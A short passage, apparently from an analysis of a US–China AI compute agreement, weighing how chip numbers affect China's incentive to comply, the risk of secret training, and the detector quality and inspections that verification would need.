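
More chips make the agreement more valuable to China, so a weaker detector is enough to keep China in it. But if China can install the chips anywhere, they also make secret training more likely to succeed, and the verifier needs a better detector than in the original example. The United States would have to accept a smaller lead in exchange for inspection, and China would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most advanced data centres.
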